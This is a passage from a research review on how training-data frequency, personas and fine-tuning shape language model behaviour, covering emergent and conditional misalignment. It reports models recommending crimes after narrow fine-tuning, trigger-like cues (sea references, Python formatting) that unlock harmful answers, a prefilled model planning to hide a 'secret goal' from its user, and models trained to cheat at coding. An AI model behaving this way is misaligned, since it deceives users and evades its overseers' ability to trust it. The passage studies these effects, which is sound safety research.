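Researchers can also alter the training text as well as count it, as Kandpal and colleagues did by deleting documents. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 from just before it learned certain facts, replaced some of the documents that came next, and repeated that part of the training. When they replaced every document in which a fact's subject and object co-occurred, the model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than always choosing the most common answer would give. When they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, the model learned none of the facts, but this meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

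Co-occurrence therefore causes learning, but it isn't the only cause. The model had already trained on earlier text containing some co-occurrences, which the experiment didn't change. The model may also combine facts from documents that each contain only part of the connection.

Work on the months of the year suggests another reason why deleting co-occurrences may not be enough. Language models tend to represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to co-occurrence, since how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Yet in simple models that learn only from word co-occurrence, the circle remained even after every sentence that mentions two months was removed. Karkada and colleagues attribute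 this to the many other words whose use also varies with the time of year. Presumably a model can learn from words such as "snow" and "harvest" that January is close to December and far from August.

The same could be true of AI and scheming. A model might still connect the two after a developer deleted every passage in which an AI schemes, because both terms also appear near "control", "escape" and "shutdown". None of these studies tested this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that keyword filtering would work well.

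Other experiments have addressed the objection that rare things are harder. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares two ways of stating the same fact. Models recognised the fact more readily when the frequent name was the subject and the rare one was the object than the other way round, and the fact's difficulty can't explain this because both versions state the same fact. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, filtered two corpora to bring their word frequencies closer to those in a set of seven tests, while keeping the amount of training the same. With one corpus, accuracy on those tests rose at every step, by about 14 points per bit of improvement in the match, but accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend, so the benefit depended on which words the researchers had favoured.

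### When frequency decides the answer

Frequency can influence which of two options a model picks, as well as which facts it learns. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever name had appeared more often in their training data. Later they tended to pick by position, for example by choosing the first name. Some eventually learned to compare the sizes.

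Chan and colleagues tested whether frequency was the cause by training small models on text chosen to mention every country about equally often. The early preference for common names became much weaker, and it almost disappeared when they also balanced the practice questions mixed into the text. They acknowledge that the balanced text differed in other ways. For example, getting more mentions of Madagascar may require replacing articles about American politics with articles about tropical fruit.

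OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters showed a similar sequence. At the largest model's first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Those included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller or lower option, where the famous name is usually wrong, so the model's preference for famous names didn't just reflect partial knowledge of the right answers. By the end of pretraining, other strategies had largely replaced this preference.

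Models therefore seem to rely on a preference for common names until they learn a better rule. They could plausibly learn about characters in the same way, first learning how common scheming is overall and later who tends to scheme. But this is a guess, since comparing countries is very different from predicting a character's conduct.

Frequency also affects what models mention when they aren't given options to choose from. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024), OLMo-7B wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures and favoured extremely common items whichever culture the prompt named. This is close to salience in the strict sense, because the same items came up in contexts that called for different ones. The finding doesn't cover how models behave when the prompt suggests no topic.

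### What the counts leave out

These results are good evidence that frequency has an effect that doesn't depend on personas. If the concept itself changes the likely speaker, the persona explanation would predict good performance on rare topics, but the models did worse on them. A sentence about the star Arcturus, for example, probably comes from someone interested in astronomy, who should be better than average at naming constellations.

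It is much less clear that frequency affects conduct. Most of these studies measure how well the model represents a concept, and the work on food and clothing concerns the topic rate. None measures the behaviour rate, such as how often a character lies when lying is an option. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against reading too much into them, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. For example, a model needs a good representation of deception to write an honest character who catches a liar.

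The thresholds may not matter much for scheming either. A few thousand co-occurrences is very little in a corpus of trillions of tokens, and AI and deception must appear together far more often. If the pair behaved like a capital and its country, a developer could delete half of the stories about deceptive AIs with little effect on how well the model represents the idea, but that comparison is a big assumption given the weaker results for commonsense relations.

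Counts are also a poor record of who did what. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 documents that their program had marked as relevant to a trivia question, and only a third contained enough information to answer it. A search for "AI" near "deceive" would be worse, since it would return stories in which an AI deceives its makers, stories in which it refuses to, and news reports about companies that deceived customers about their AI. If someone read them all and kept only the first group, the count would measure how AI characters behave in the corpus, which is what a model learns according to the persona explanation.

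One experiment in *Rewriting History* comes closer to separating concept frequency from persona. Language models often link professions to the gender that is more common in them, and may misread a sentence in which a developer is "she". Nadkarni and colleagues switched the pronouns in training documents that mentioned such professions to the less expected gender, then repeated part of the training. In both models they tested, the accuracy gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that don't shrank. The edits changed the gender of the people in the documents without changing how often the professions appeared. The experiment tested grammar rather than behaviour, but one could edit stories about scheming in the same way, changing only whether the schemer is a human or a machine and keeping the plot.

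## What models write about when no topic is given

Someone who turns to sailing at every lull in a conversation probably thinks about sailing a lot. Researchers can look for salience in language models in a similar way, by giving a model a prompt that suggests no topic, collecting thousands of continuations and counting what they are about. In the notation used earlier, the share of continuations about topic c is

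p(c | x) = Σ over r of p(r | x) × p(c | r, x)

When a prompt gives no topic, a topic's share of the model's writing is its rate averaged over all the speakers the prompt allows, using each speaker's role weight. A topic can have a large share because speakers of all kinds bring it up, which is salience in the strict sense. It can also have a large share without being salient in that sense, if the model often writes as one kind of speaker who talks about little else.

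### Sampling from an empty prompt

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) prompted base models with only the marker for the start of a document and collected 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each. Another language model sorted the texts into web pages, code, academic writing, reference works and books. For models trained on one of three public corpora, the researchers compared each category's share of the model's texts with its share of the training corpus. The correlation was 0.92 for web pages, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic writing and 0.68 for code, but only 0.37 for books. The figure for books may be low partly because the researchers instructed the sorting model to label anything that might be a web article as web text.

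This is good evidence that a base model's unprompted output reflects its corpus, at least for broad kinds of document. Whether the same is true of a concept such as betrayal is a separate question. The samples also suggest that the subject often follows from the kind of document. OPT-6.7B wrote a forum argument about getting a dog, and Pythia-410M wrote a patent for removing solid waste from a power station's waste stream. Waste streams come up more often in patents than in most other writing, so Pythia-410M probably wrote about one because it was writing a patent.

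The results also depend on the *temperature*, T, used to draw each token. This setting raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, then at T = 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%. A low temperature therefore makes common topics look more dominant than they are.

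The effect can also build up as a text goes on. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that at low temperatures, even the base version of Llama 3.1 70B became increasingly certain of the next token as it wrote. At a temperature of 1, its certainty stayed about the same.

The sampling studies discussed here all use a temperature of 1. Two of them also use a setting called top-p, set to 0.9, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In the example above, the third token would never appear. This cutoff should make little difference to a topic that comes up a quarter of the time, but a rare topic could appear much less often than the model's own probabilities imply.

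### Topic preferences in four model families

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used very short prompts instead of empty ones. They wrote 36 prompts in six styles, including "Actually,", "Let's think step by step.", "This paper discusses" and single punctuation marks. They collected 16,000 texts from each of 16 models and used one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to label the texts by subject.

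The model families differed clearly in their subjects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Together, these two subjects made up 22.7% of the output from Alibaba's Qwen models and 19.9% from DeepSeek's. Meta's Llama models wrote the least about technical subjects and the most about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek's models wrote about religion 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen's models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

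All 16 models were post-trained, so these are not the preferences of base models. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, though, which is the set of markers that normally show whose turn it is in a conversation. With the template, a model given "Let's think step by step." would often ask what the user wanted to think about. The template also made responses less varied when the models had a task. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly called it a river or a weaver, but without the template they also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

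Leaving out the template doesn't turn a post-trained model back into a base model. Some evidence comes from texts in which the model got stuck repeating a phrase. This happened in 6.8% of all outputs, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and the loop usually continued until the text reached its maximum length. Kwon and Zou cut each text off where the repetition began, because the rest would reveal little about the model's range of subjects. When they examined the repeated phrases, they found that more than a quarter of those from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite expressions such as "let me know" or "best regards", which suggests that something like the Assistant was still present.

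The wording of the prompt mattered too. Two random halves of the prompts, each with the same mix of styles, gave similar results, but different styles gave different results. Mathematics and programming were among the most common topics after openings such as "Actually,", step-by-step phrases and bare punctuation, while openings such as "This study analyzes" led to more medicine and biology. "This study analyzes" doesn't name a subject, but it suggests a scientist writing an abstract, so a prompt with no topic can still imply a particular kind of speaker.

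Kwon and Zou guess that Qwen writes exam questions because its training data contains large amounts of exam material. They also suggest that mathematics and programming rank in every model family's top five topics because developers train on so much of both. These explanations are plausible, but Kwon and Zou didn't have the training data to check them. One of the free samples that Liu and colleagues published from the base model Qwen2-72B is a multiple-choice exercise about the price of cinema tickets. Qwen may therefore have tended to write exam questions before post-training, though this is only one example.

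How often a model writes about a topic is also a poor guide to how well it performs on that topic. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but according to Kwon and Zou it isn't necessarily worse than the other model families on legal tests. A model may represent a subject well and still seldom write about it, so free sampling gives different evidence from the corpus studies of accuracy and internal representations.

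### How post-training changes the topics

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared post-trained models with their base versions to find out what post-training does. They tested eight model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. Their prompts asked about solutions to climate change without specifying which one to discuss. They combined four adjectives, four nouns and four aims to make 64 wordings, such as a request for "the most promising concrete pathway to resolve the climate crisis", and sampled 50 responses to each wording from each model.

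A language model extracted key terms from the answers. The researchers sorted a sample of 12,000 terms into topics, partly by hand, and a program assigned the rest by similarity. This produced 48 topics, including carbon pricing and coastal flooding. The program's assignments matched a human check nearly 90% of the time.

For each topic, they then estimated the probability p that a given model would mention it in response to a given wording:

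log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β + γ(family) + δ(wording)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a mention, and α is the baseline for base models. γ accounts for families that mention the topic unusually often, and δ accounts for wordings that invite a mention. β is the quantity of interest. It is zero for base models, takes one value for post-trained models of similar size (usually around 8 billion parameters), and takes another for larger post-trained models. It measures the change shared by the eight families, so one unusual family or leading question should have little influence on it.

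Renewable energy gained the most prominence. For the larger models, its β was 3.8, which multiplies the odds of the topic appearing by about 45. Peter and colleagues describe this as making the topic almost 50 times more likely, but that treats odds as probabilities. If a topic came up in 10% of the base models' answers, multiplying its odds by 45 would raise the share to 83%, or about eight times as often. This β also includes any effect of model size, because it compares large post-trained models with small base models.

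Socio-political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy were among the topics that became less prominent. The β for nuclear energy was about −2, which cuts the odds to roughly a seventh, so a 10% share would fall to 1.5%. But a group of newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the older post-trained models did, and alternative economic systems even less often.

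Peter and colleagues conclude that post-training favours technical solutions over political ones. They found a similar narrowing when they repeated the experiment with poverty and homelessness. After post-training, retraining workers and universal basic income came up more often, while pension reform and landlord reform came up less. But universal basic income is not really a technical solution, so post-training may favour solutions that are already well known.

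A change of speaker could also explain much of the shift. The researchers had to word the prompts differently for the two kinds of model. Post-trained models received an instruction ("In a sentence, describe…"), while base models had to continue a sentence in the first person ("If I had to describe… I would write the following:"). The second wording invites a personal opinion, and the published base-model examples read like personal opinions. Base OLMo 3 wrote that economic growth was to blame and that this might sound absurd, and base Qwen 3 wrote a recommendation to give up meat. When prompted for the best "concrete" solution, the post-trained OLMo 3 described a building made of reinforced concrete.

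### One speaker or many

G. and Lindsey tested how often a model picks the same topic when it has a free choice. They used eight prompts of the form "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", replacing the food with a sport, a chemical element, a philosopher and so on. They sampled 50 answers to each from a post-trained model and its base version. On all eight prompts, the post-trained model named fewer different things and gave its most common answer more often than the base model did.

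The post-trained model also seemed to select a topic before writing its first word. Another test added a prefill, text placed at the start of the answer, such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model was less certain of the words that followed when the prompt had asked only for some food than when the prompt had asked about haggis. The base model was more certain after the general prompt. This makes sense if the post-trained model had been about to discuss another food, while the base model had not selected one and the prefill narrowed its options.

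Post-training may reduce the variety of topics a model writes about without making any topic more salient. A base model may answer as a different person each time, and each person may strongly prefer a different topic. If post-training makes one speaker, the Assistant, far more likely than the others, the answers will become less varied even if every speaker's topic rates stay the same.

Other results in G. and Lindsey fit this explanation. Five post-trained models were much more certain of the next token when writing the Assistant's turns than when predicting the user's. In Llama 3.1 70B, certainty was highest when the model both wrote and reread a text as the default Assistant, and somewhat lower when it did so as another character, such as a pirate. These tests measured certainty about tokens rather than topics, so a more direct test would be to ask the post-trained model to name a food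 while playing a pirate, a nurse and a retired judge. If all of them still favoured the Assistant's usual choice, the food itself would have become salient.

### A secret goal and a coin flip

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which the model had much less to fill in. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and prefilled the start of its private reasoning with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned to steer the conversation away from the subject, and then gave the user a harmless answer.

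The prefill had already introduced the idea of a secret goal, so the continuation is no evidence that Claude has one. It does show which goal the model treated as plausible for an AI that is hiding one. Marks and colleagues find it extremely unlikely that anything in post-training rewarded a wish to make paperclips, and conclude that the model drew on AI characters in its pretraining text. The answer probably did come from pretraining text, but paperclips also appear near "AI" and "goal" in many essays by human authors, so the association between the words could be enough to produce it.

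Changing the speaker would also help here. If a hotel receptionist in a story about AI had a secret goal, and it also turned out to be paperclips, the association would be the better explanation. A single published continuation can't settle this, and it comes from a post-trained model.

In the coin-flip experiment described earlier, the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome that led to the task it liked, while its base model had no clear preference. Marks and colleagues combined five liked tasks with five disliked ones and used each pair twice with heads and tails swapped, so a general preference for the word "heads" can't explain the results. The base model's training data surely contains many more exercises about dice than scripts for poisoning a water supply, but that difference didn't affect its predictions about the coin. A topic's frequency doesn't seem to matter much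 when the context already determines the probabilities.

Marks and colleagues consider two explanations besides persona leakage. The underlying model may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or it may have learned to predict that events will turn out as the Assistant would wish. Whichever is right, an unformatted prompt doesn't remove the effects of post-training. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no dialogue or Assistant, the model always changed the subject. A topic may therefore be missing from a post-trained model's free samples because the model avoids it, even if it was common in pretraining.

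### Tracing a preference to the corpus

These experiments leave little doubt that models have topic preferences and that post-training changes them. To attribute a preference to frequency, one would also have to count how often the topic appears in the training text. Only Liu and colleagues compared a model's output with its training text in this way, and they did so for five kinds of document. Extending the comparison to topics would be fairly easy, because OLMo 3 is one of the eight model families in the climate study and its training data is public. One could count how often the 48 climate topics appear in that data and check whether the base model mentions them in similar proportions.

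Even if a base model mentioned topics about as often as its corpus does, the match would not show whether the model had learned who talks about them. Nuclear power might be common in the corpus because people of all kinds discuss it, or because engineers discuss it at great length. One could start the model's texts in different ways, for example as a school essay, a letter to a local newspaper and an engineer's report, and compare each with the same kind of document in the corpus. If nuclear power came up more often in the model's essays and letters than in real ones, its overall frequency would be affecting what the model writes even as speakers who seldom mention it. If each kind of text matched its counterpart in the corpus, the model would have learned who talks about nuclear power, and the overall frequency would add little to the explanation.

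## Small additions of text and how far their effects spread

A base model trains on trillions of tokens, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a particular habit. Researchers can instead train an existing model a little more on new text they choose, and compare its behaviour before and after.

The new text sometimes affects what the model writes about other matters, and it can do so in two ways. A word or subject may become more salient and turn up where it doesn't belong, as when someone back from a beekeeping course mentions bees at a funeral. Or a character's conduct may change, which suggests a change of persona, as when someone who has started spending time with card cheats begins cheating on their taxes.

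### A word in the wrong place

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one strange text at a time. One text describes the centre of a hurricane as a popular gathering place and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand and human skin, and described polluted water as often a muddy brown but sometimes vermilion.

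The researchers had 1,320 such texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords, which included "haggis", "electrician" and "Tajikistan". The texts ranged from true statements to scrambled words. In each experiment, one text replaced one of the eight examples in every batch for 20 to 40 batches. The other examples came from Wikipedia or a set of ordinary instructions. They ran these experiments on Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma models and on Meta's Llama.

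They measured the spread with a *priming score*:

S = average over openings x of [ P_after(keyword | x) / P_before(keyword | x) ]

The openings, such as "The color of the sand typically is", share the keyword's theme but are unrelated to the text. A score of 1 means no change. If the probability of "vermilion" after one opening rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, that opening contributes 100 to the average, so a word can have a high score and still be rare. In some cases, though, the keyword replaced an answer to which the model had given a high probability, such as grey for sand.

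Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements taken before training and found that the best predictor of the score was the probability the model already gave the keyword at its place in the text. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand and caused very little when it was above. The pattern held across all three model families and appeared after training on a text just three times, once every 20 batches. Texts repeated equally often had very different effects depending on how surprising the keyword was, so a word's frequency in training is only part of the explanation.

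One possible reason is that memorising a surprising word requires a larger change to the model, which also affects other contexts. In PaLM 2, priming increased along with memorisation in the first few training steps, but in Llama and Gemma it didn't. Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

The researchers tested whether the surprise itself caused the priming. They took 48 of the texts that caused the most priming and rewrote them so that related words led up to the keyword. One text, for example, described ripe bananas as vermilion. The new version mentions the usual yellow, then a bright red-orange, and only then vermilion, which makes the word easier to predict without changing the claim. This "stepping-stone" method reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Some of the reduction could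 be chance, because the researchers had picked the most extreme cases, but two other ways of rewriting the texts reduced priming less.

The other remedy changes the training instead of the text. Learning a text changes some of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, much more than others. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of these changes, PaLM 2 retained the text about as well, but its priming score fell by a median of 96%. This surprised them, because the largest changes are usually the ones worth keeping. Apparently a model can retain a text with little effect on unrelated answers.

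The openings had no particular speaker, so the experiments can't fully show whether this is salience in the strict sense, which would hold whoever is speaking. A persona explanation seems strained, however. A writer who makes up facts about joy might well make up a colour for sand, but would have no reason to choose the same colour. The spread was also limited, since learning about vermilion had much less effect on openings about jobs or countries than on openings about colours.

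If the threshold applies to plots as well as words, another story about a scheming AI should have little effect on a model's behavior in other contexts, because a model trained on hundreds of robot rebellions can easily predict the next one. A story in which the robot hands back control might be more surprising, and its effects might spread further. But this is a large extrapolation from results on words such as "haggis" and "vermilion".

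### A subject in the background

A subject can also affect a model's activations without appearing in the model's output. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 models, each further trained on one narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake a cake. Others had learned to give risky financial advice or to play a word-guessing game.

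The researchers gave each fine-tuned model and its original version the same 10,000 ordinary web texts. They then subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, 20% to 80% of the top words, depending on the model, were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, even though the web texts had nothing to do with baking or finance.

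Adding an enlarged copy of the differences to the model's activations as it generated text also steered its output. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the baking model produced something like a cake recipe, and the finance model wrote about tripling the risk and doubling the reader's return.

An auditing agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained on, as a test of how informative the differences were. With the differences and five questions to the models, it identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. So the subject of the training was often salient inside a model that seldom mentioned it in conversation.

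Minder, Dumas and colleagues think the models had overfitted. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the next document better by assuming from the first token that it is about baking too. They tested this by replacing the relevant part of the activations with the original model's. The models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, as expected, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

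Mixing in ordinary text makes the assumption wrong for many of the documents, so training discourages it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added varying amounts of web text. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the bias considerably, and with equal numbers the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the general subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama, which may explain some of the drop in bias. Broad training on ordinary chats left little or no trace.

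This makes the bias a poor model of concept frequency in pretraining. The bias depends on a subject appearing in nearly every document, and no subject in an ordinary corpus is nearly that common.

### A trait that belongs to a name

An older experiment tested whether a model can learn one character's behavior from descriptions alone. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Raccoon replies to an adjective with its opposite, and Quokka always says that it is helpful, harmless and honest. They trained the base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no example replies. They then gave it a question addressed to Pangolin, without mentioning German, and let it write the reply.

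Repeating a description was evidently not enough, and the model needed training text that stated the fact in many forms. After training on the same description 300 times, the model responded correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Training on 300 different paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots doing what their descriptions said raised it to 37%.

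The average combines very different results for each chatbot. In the version with examples, the largest GPT-3 always gave Quokka's phrase and gave the right opposite as Raccoon 70% of the time, but it never answered in German as Pangolin. Strangely, it answered mostly in German in a harder test that mentioned only the company that made Pangolin, at least with one wording of the prompt.

The training data described all seven chatbots equally often, so a model that had learned only how common each behaviour was should have behaved the same way whichever chatbot it was playing. However, each chatbot's test questions suited its task, and an adjective on its own might suggest giving its opposite. Berglund and colleagues repeated the experiment with other tasks, excluding any whose inputs revealed the task, and again found that larger models did better.

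Another of their experiments balanced the frequencies more directly. Two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the model also saw an unsourced description that matched one of the two. When the unsourced descriptions matched TechNews 75% of the time, the model preferred TechNews's account of the remaining 20 chatbots in 92% of cases. It had seen both accounts of those 20 equally often, so it must have learned which source was more reliable, much as a reader of Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia would.

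When the researchers rewarded the trait under one chatbot's name, it spread slightly to other names. They trained LLaMA-7B, as Pangolin, to write positive film reviews, with a reward ten times as large for writing in German. Only models that had seen descriptions of Pangolin discovered the extra reward, and they soon wrote in German 88% of the time. Two other chatbots, Barracuda and Narwhal, also began to use German more often, but the increase was at most about a tenth of Pangolin's.

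### Bad advice about cars

In emergent misalignment, the trained behavior spreads much further. Betley's models were trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code supplied without a warning, and later praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that 20% of the models' answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a wider set of 48 fixed in advance.

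Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong answers about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. The retrained version suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

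None of these three suggestions involves cars. In the vermilion experiment, the word spread and nothing suggested a change in the speaker's character. Here the conduct spread without the subject of cars. This is hard to explain by salience, even the salience of wrongdoing in general, because the model recommended crimes rather than merely mentioning them.

OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. Someone who deliberately gives bad advice about brakes probably can't be trusted with money either. The company also found that internal features for morally questionable characters became more active after this training. The effect was easy to reverse, at least on the surface. A model trained on insecure code returned to 0% misalignment after training on 120 examples of secure code.

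This explanation is easier to give in hindsight. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict them. It proposes another reason for the spread, that behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution for the model to learn than behaving badly on one subject.

One test separates the persona explanation from the idea that the spread is a by-product of learning each narrow task. It divides a fixed number of bad examples among medicine, finance, sport and code. This should reduce the spread if it is a by-product, but increase it if the persona explanation is right, because someone who is wrong about four subjects is more likely to be a generally bad adviser than someone who is wrong about one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that the spread grew, and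 by more than the variety of the data alone could explain. This is one of the few predictions on which the two explanations clearly differ, though the test used a single model with 14 billion parameters.

The same work reports a result that fits the persona explanation less well, and it concerns the best-known evidence for that explanation, insecure code presented as course material. In the 14-billion-parameter model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The educational framing therefore did not reduce misaligned answers, although a more sensitive measure, taken at the first step of training, showed a small difference in the expected direction.

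Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers caused misalignment, and the most upvoted answers also caused some, though less. It's hard to explain the effect of the upvoted answers by a villainous persona, since a villain is unlikely to have written them. Further training of any kind may overwrite some of a model's earlier safety training. If so, a persona is needed to explain only the additional harm from bad examples.

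### Fish, Python and other cues

According to a rival account, the bad behaviour spreads from one subject to another through some feature that the prompts share. If a model learns to give harmful answers whenever a prompt has a certain format, it will do so on any subject in that format, and changing the format should restore its good behaviour even though the speaker is the same. A persona with consistent values, however, should behave badly in either format.

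Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Neither model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but some appeared when the researchers added references to the sea. When 20% of the training recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to someone who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. It gave none to the same questions without those references.

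The researchers also trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they told the same model to format its answers as Python strings, as if it were writing code, 25% were misaligned. The same instruction raised GPT-4.1's rate from at most about 2% to 43%. The Python format still brought out some misalignment when only 5% of the training examples were insecure code.

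They also looked again at the educational version of the code. After this training, GPT-4.1 seemed safe until it was told that the task was for educational purposes. In other experiments, the training examples came with an instruction that made the bad behaviour acceptable. Later instructions with a similar form could trigger misalignment even when they had the opposite meaning. If the model were only inferring a character from the prompt's meaning, an instruction to behave well should not trigger misalignment.

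These results are a serious problem for the idea that the training produces one broadly bad Assistant, but they don't rule out personas. A shared cue explains when the model misbehaves, but not why training on poisonous fish recipes leads to bad career advice, since the recipes contained no advice about making money at sea. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" as well as general ones. In the formula's terms, a mention of fish raises the role weight of a malicious adviser.

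The combination is plausible, but it makes the persona account harder to test. If the account allows a character who is malicious only when the subject is fish, the requirement that a persona's values persist across subjects no longer rules out much.

Zhang and colleagues tested the role of shared input more directly. They measured how much the activations for each test prompt overlapped with those for the training prompts before fine-tuning, and how similarly fine-tuning shifted both. At a middle layer, the overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similarly the activations shifted, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. This supports the idea that the effects of training spread to prompts that resemble the training prompts. However, the test measured activations, which can shift similarly without leading to a harmful answer,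 and it used only Qwen 2.5 models.

Bad behaviour sometimes hardly spreads. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on well-behaved examples about privacy, safety or gender equality made models behave worse, mostly on the same subject. In Llama-3.2-3B, training on privacy raised misalignment on privacy questions to 31.2%. Training on safety also raised misalignment on privacy questions, to 13%, which was the main exception to the pattern. A change in the persona's values should have affected all three subjects.

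### Goblins

A word can also spread through a persona. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which a reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. This personality wrote only 2.5% of responses but accounted for 66.7% of these mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the other personalities, which produced the remaining third.

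OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* notes that GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often. The company found many examples containing these words in the model's fine-tuning data. One character's habit had apparently made the words common in a later model's training text. The effects of persona and concept frequency are hard to separate once one model's output helps to train the next.

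Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the problem on a small scale. They trained models to mention goblins, flatter the user, reason briefly or cheat at coding tasks, each under one of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation). They then measured how far the habit remained tied to that prompt:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

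Habits learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while habits learned under some unusual prompts stayed contained. The researchers explain this with a default persona that influences the model under every prompt, so changing that persona also changes how the model behaves under other prompts. Across 120 trained models, habits stayed more contained when the training prompt's persona was further from the default one. The average correlation between distance and containment was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

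Earlier training could also change how far an effect spread. Training a model first to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default reduced the narrowness of flattery learned later under that prompt from 26.0 to 5.6 points. The narrowness for the word "goblin" fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so the word stayed more closely tied to the prompt than flattery did.

But the results fit equally well with the rival account that shared cues explain the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues represent a persona by averaging the model's activations at the end of the prompt over 10,000 web texts, and the same number could also measure the similarity of the inputs. Separating the two accounts would require pairs of prompts that describe the same character in very different words, and pairs that describe opposite characters in nearly the same words.

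### A small dose and a large corpus

These experiments show that both kinds of spread occur, but it is less clear how much either contributes to an ordinary base model. The added texts made up a very large share of the training data by the standards of pretraining. When Sun and colleagues presented the strange text only three times, it still made up at least one example in 160. At one part in 160, texts saying that joy is vermilion would fill about 37 billion of the roughly 6 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

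A corpus is also far more varied than a fine-tuning set. Dozens of kinds of writer mention AI takeover, some to warn about it and others to make fun of the idea, so the model gets plenty of evidence about who raises the subject and when. If every answer in a fine-tuning set is bad advice, the model has no evidence of where the lesson stops applying. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* makes the related point that a fixed prompt or a repeated phrase in the training data can become a condition for the behaviour. How far a lesson seems to spread in such experiments may therefore depend on details that the researchers never meant to test.

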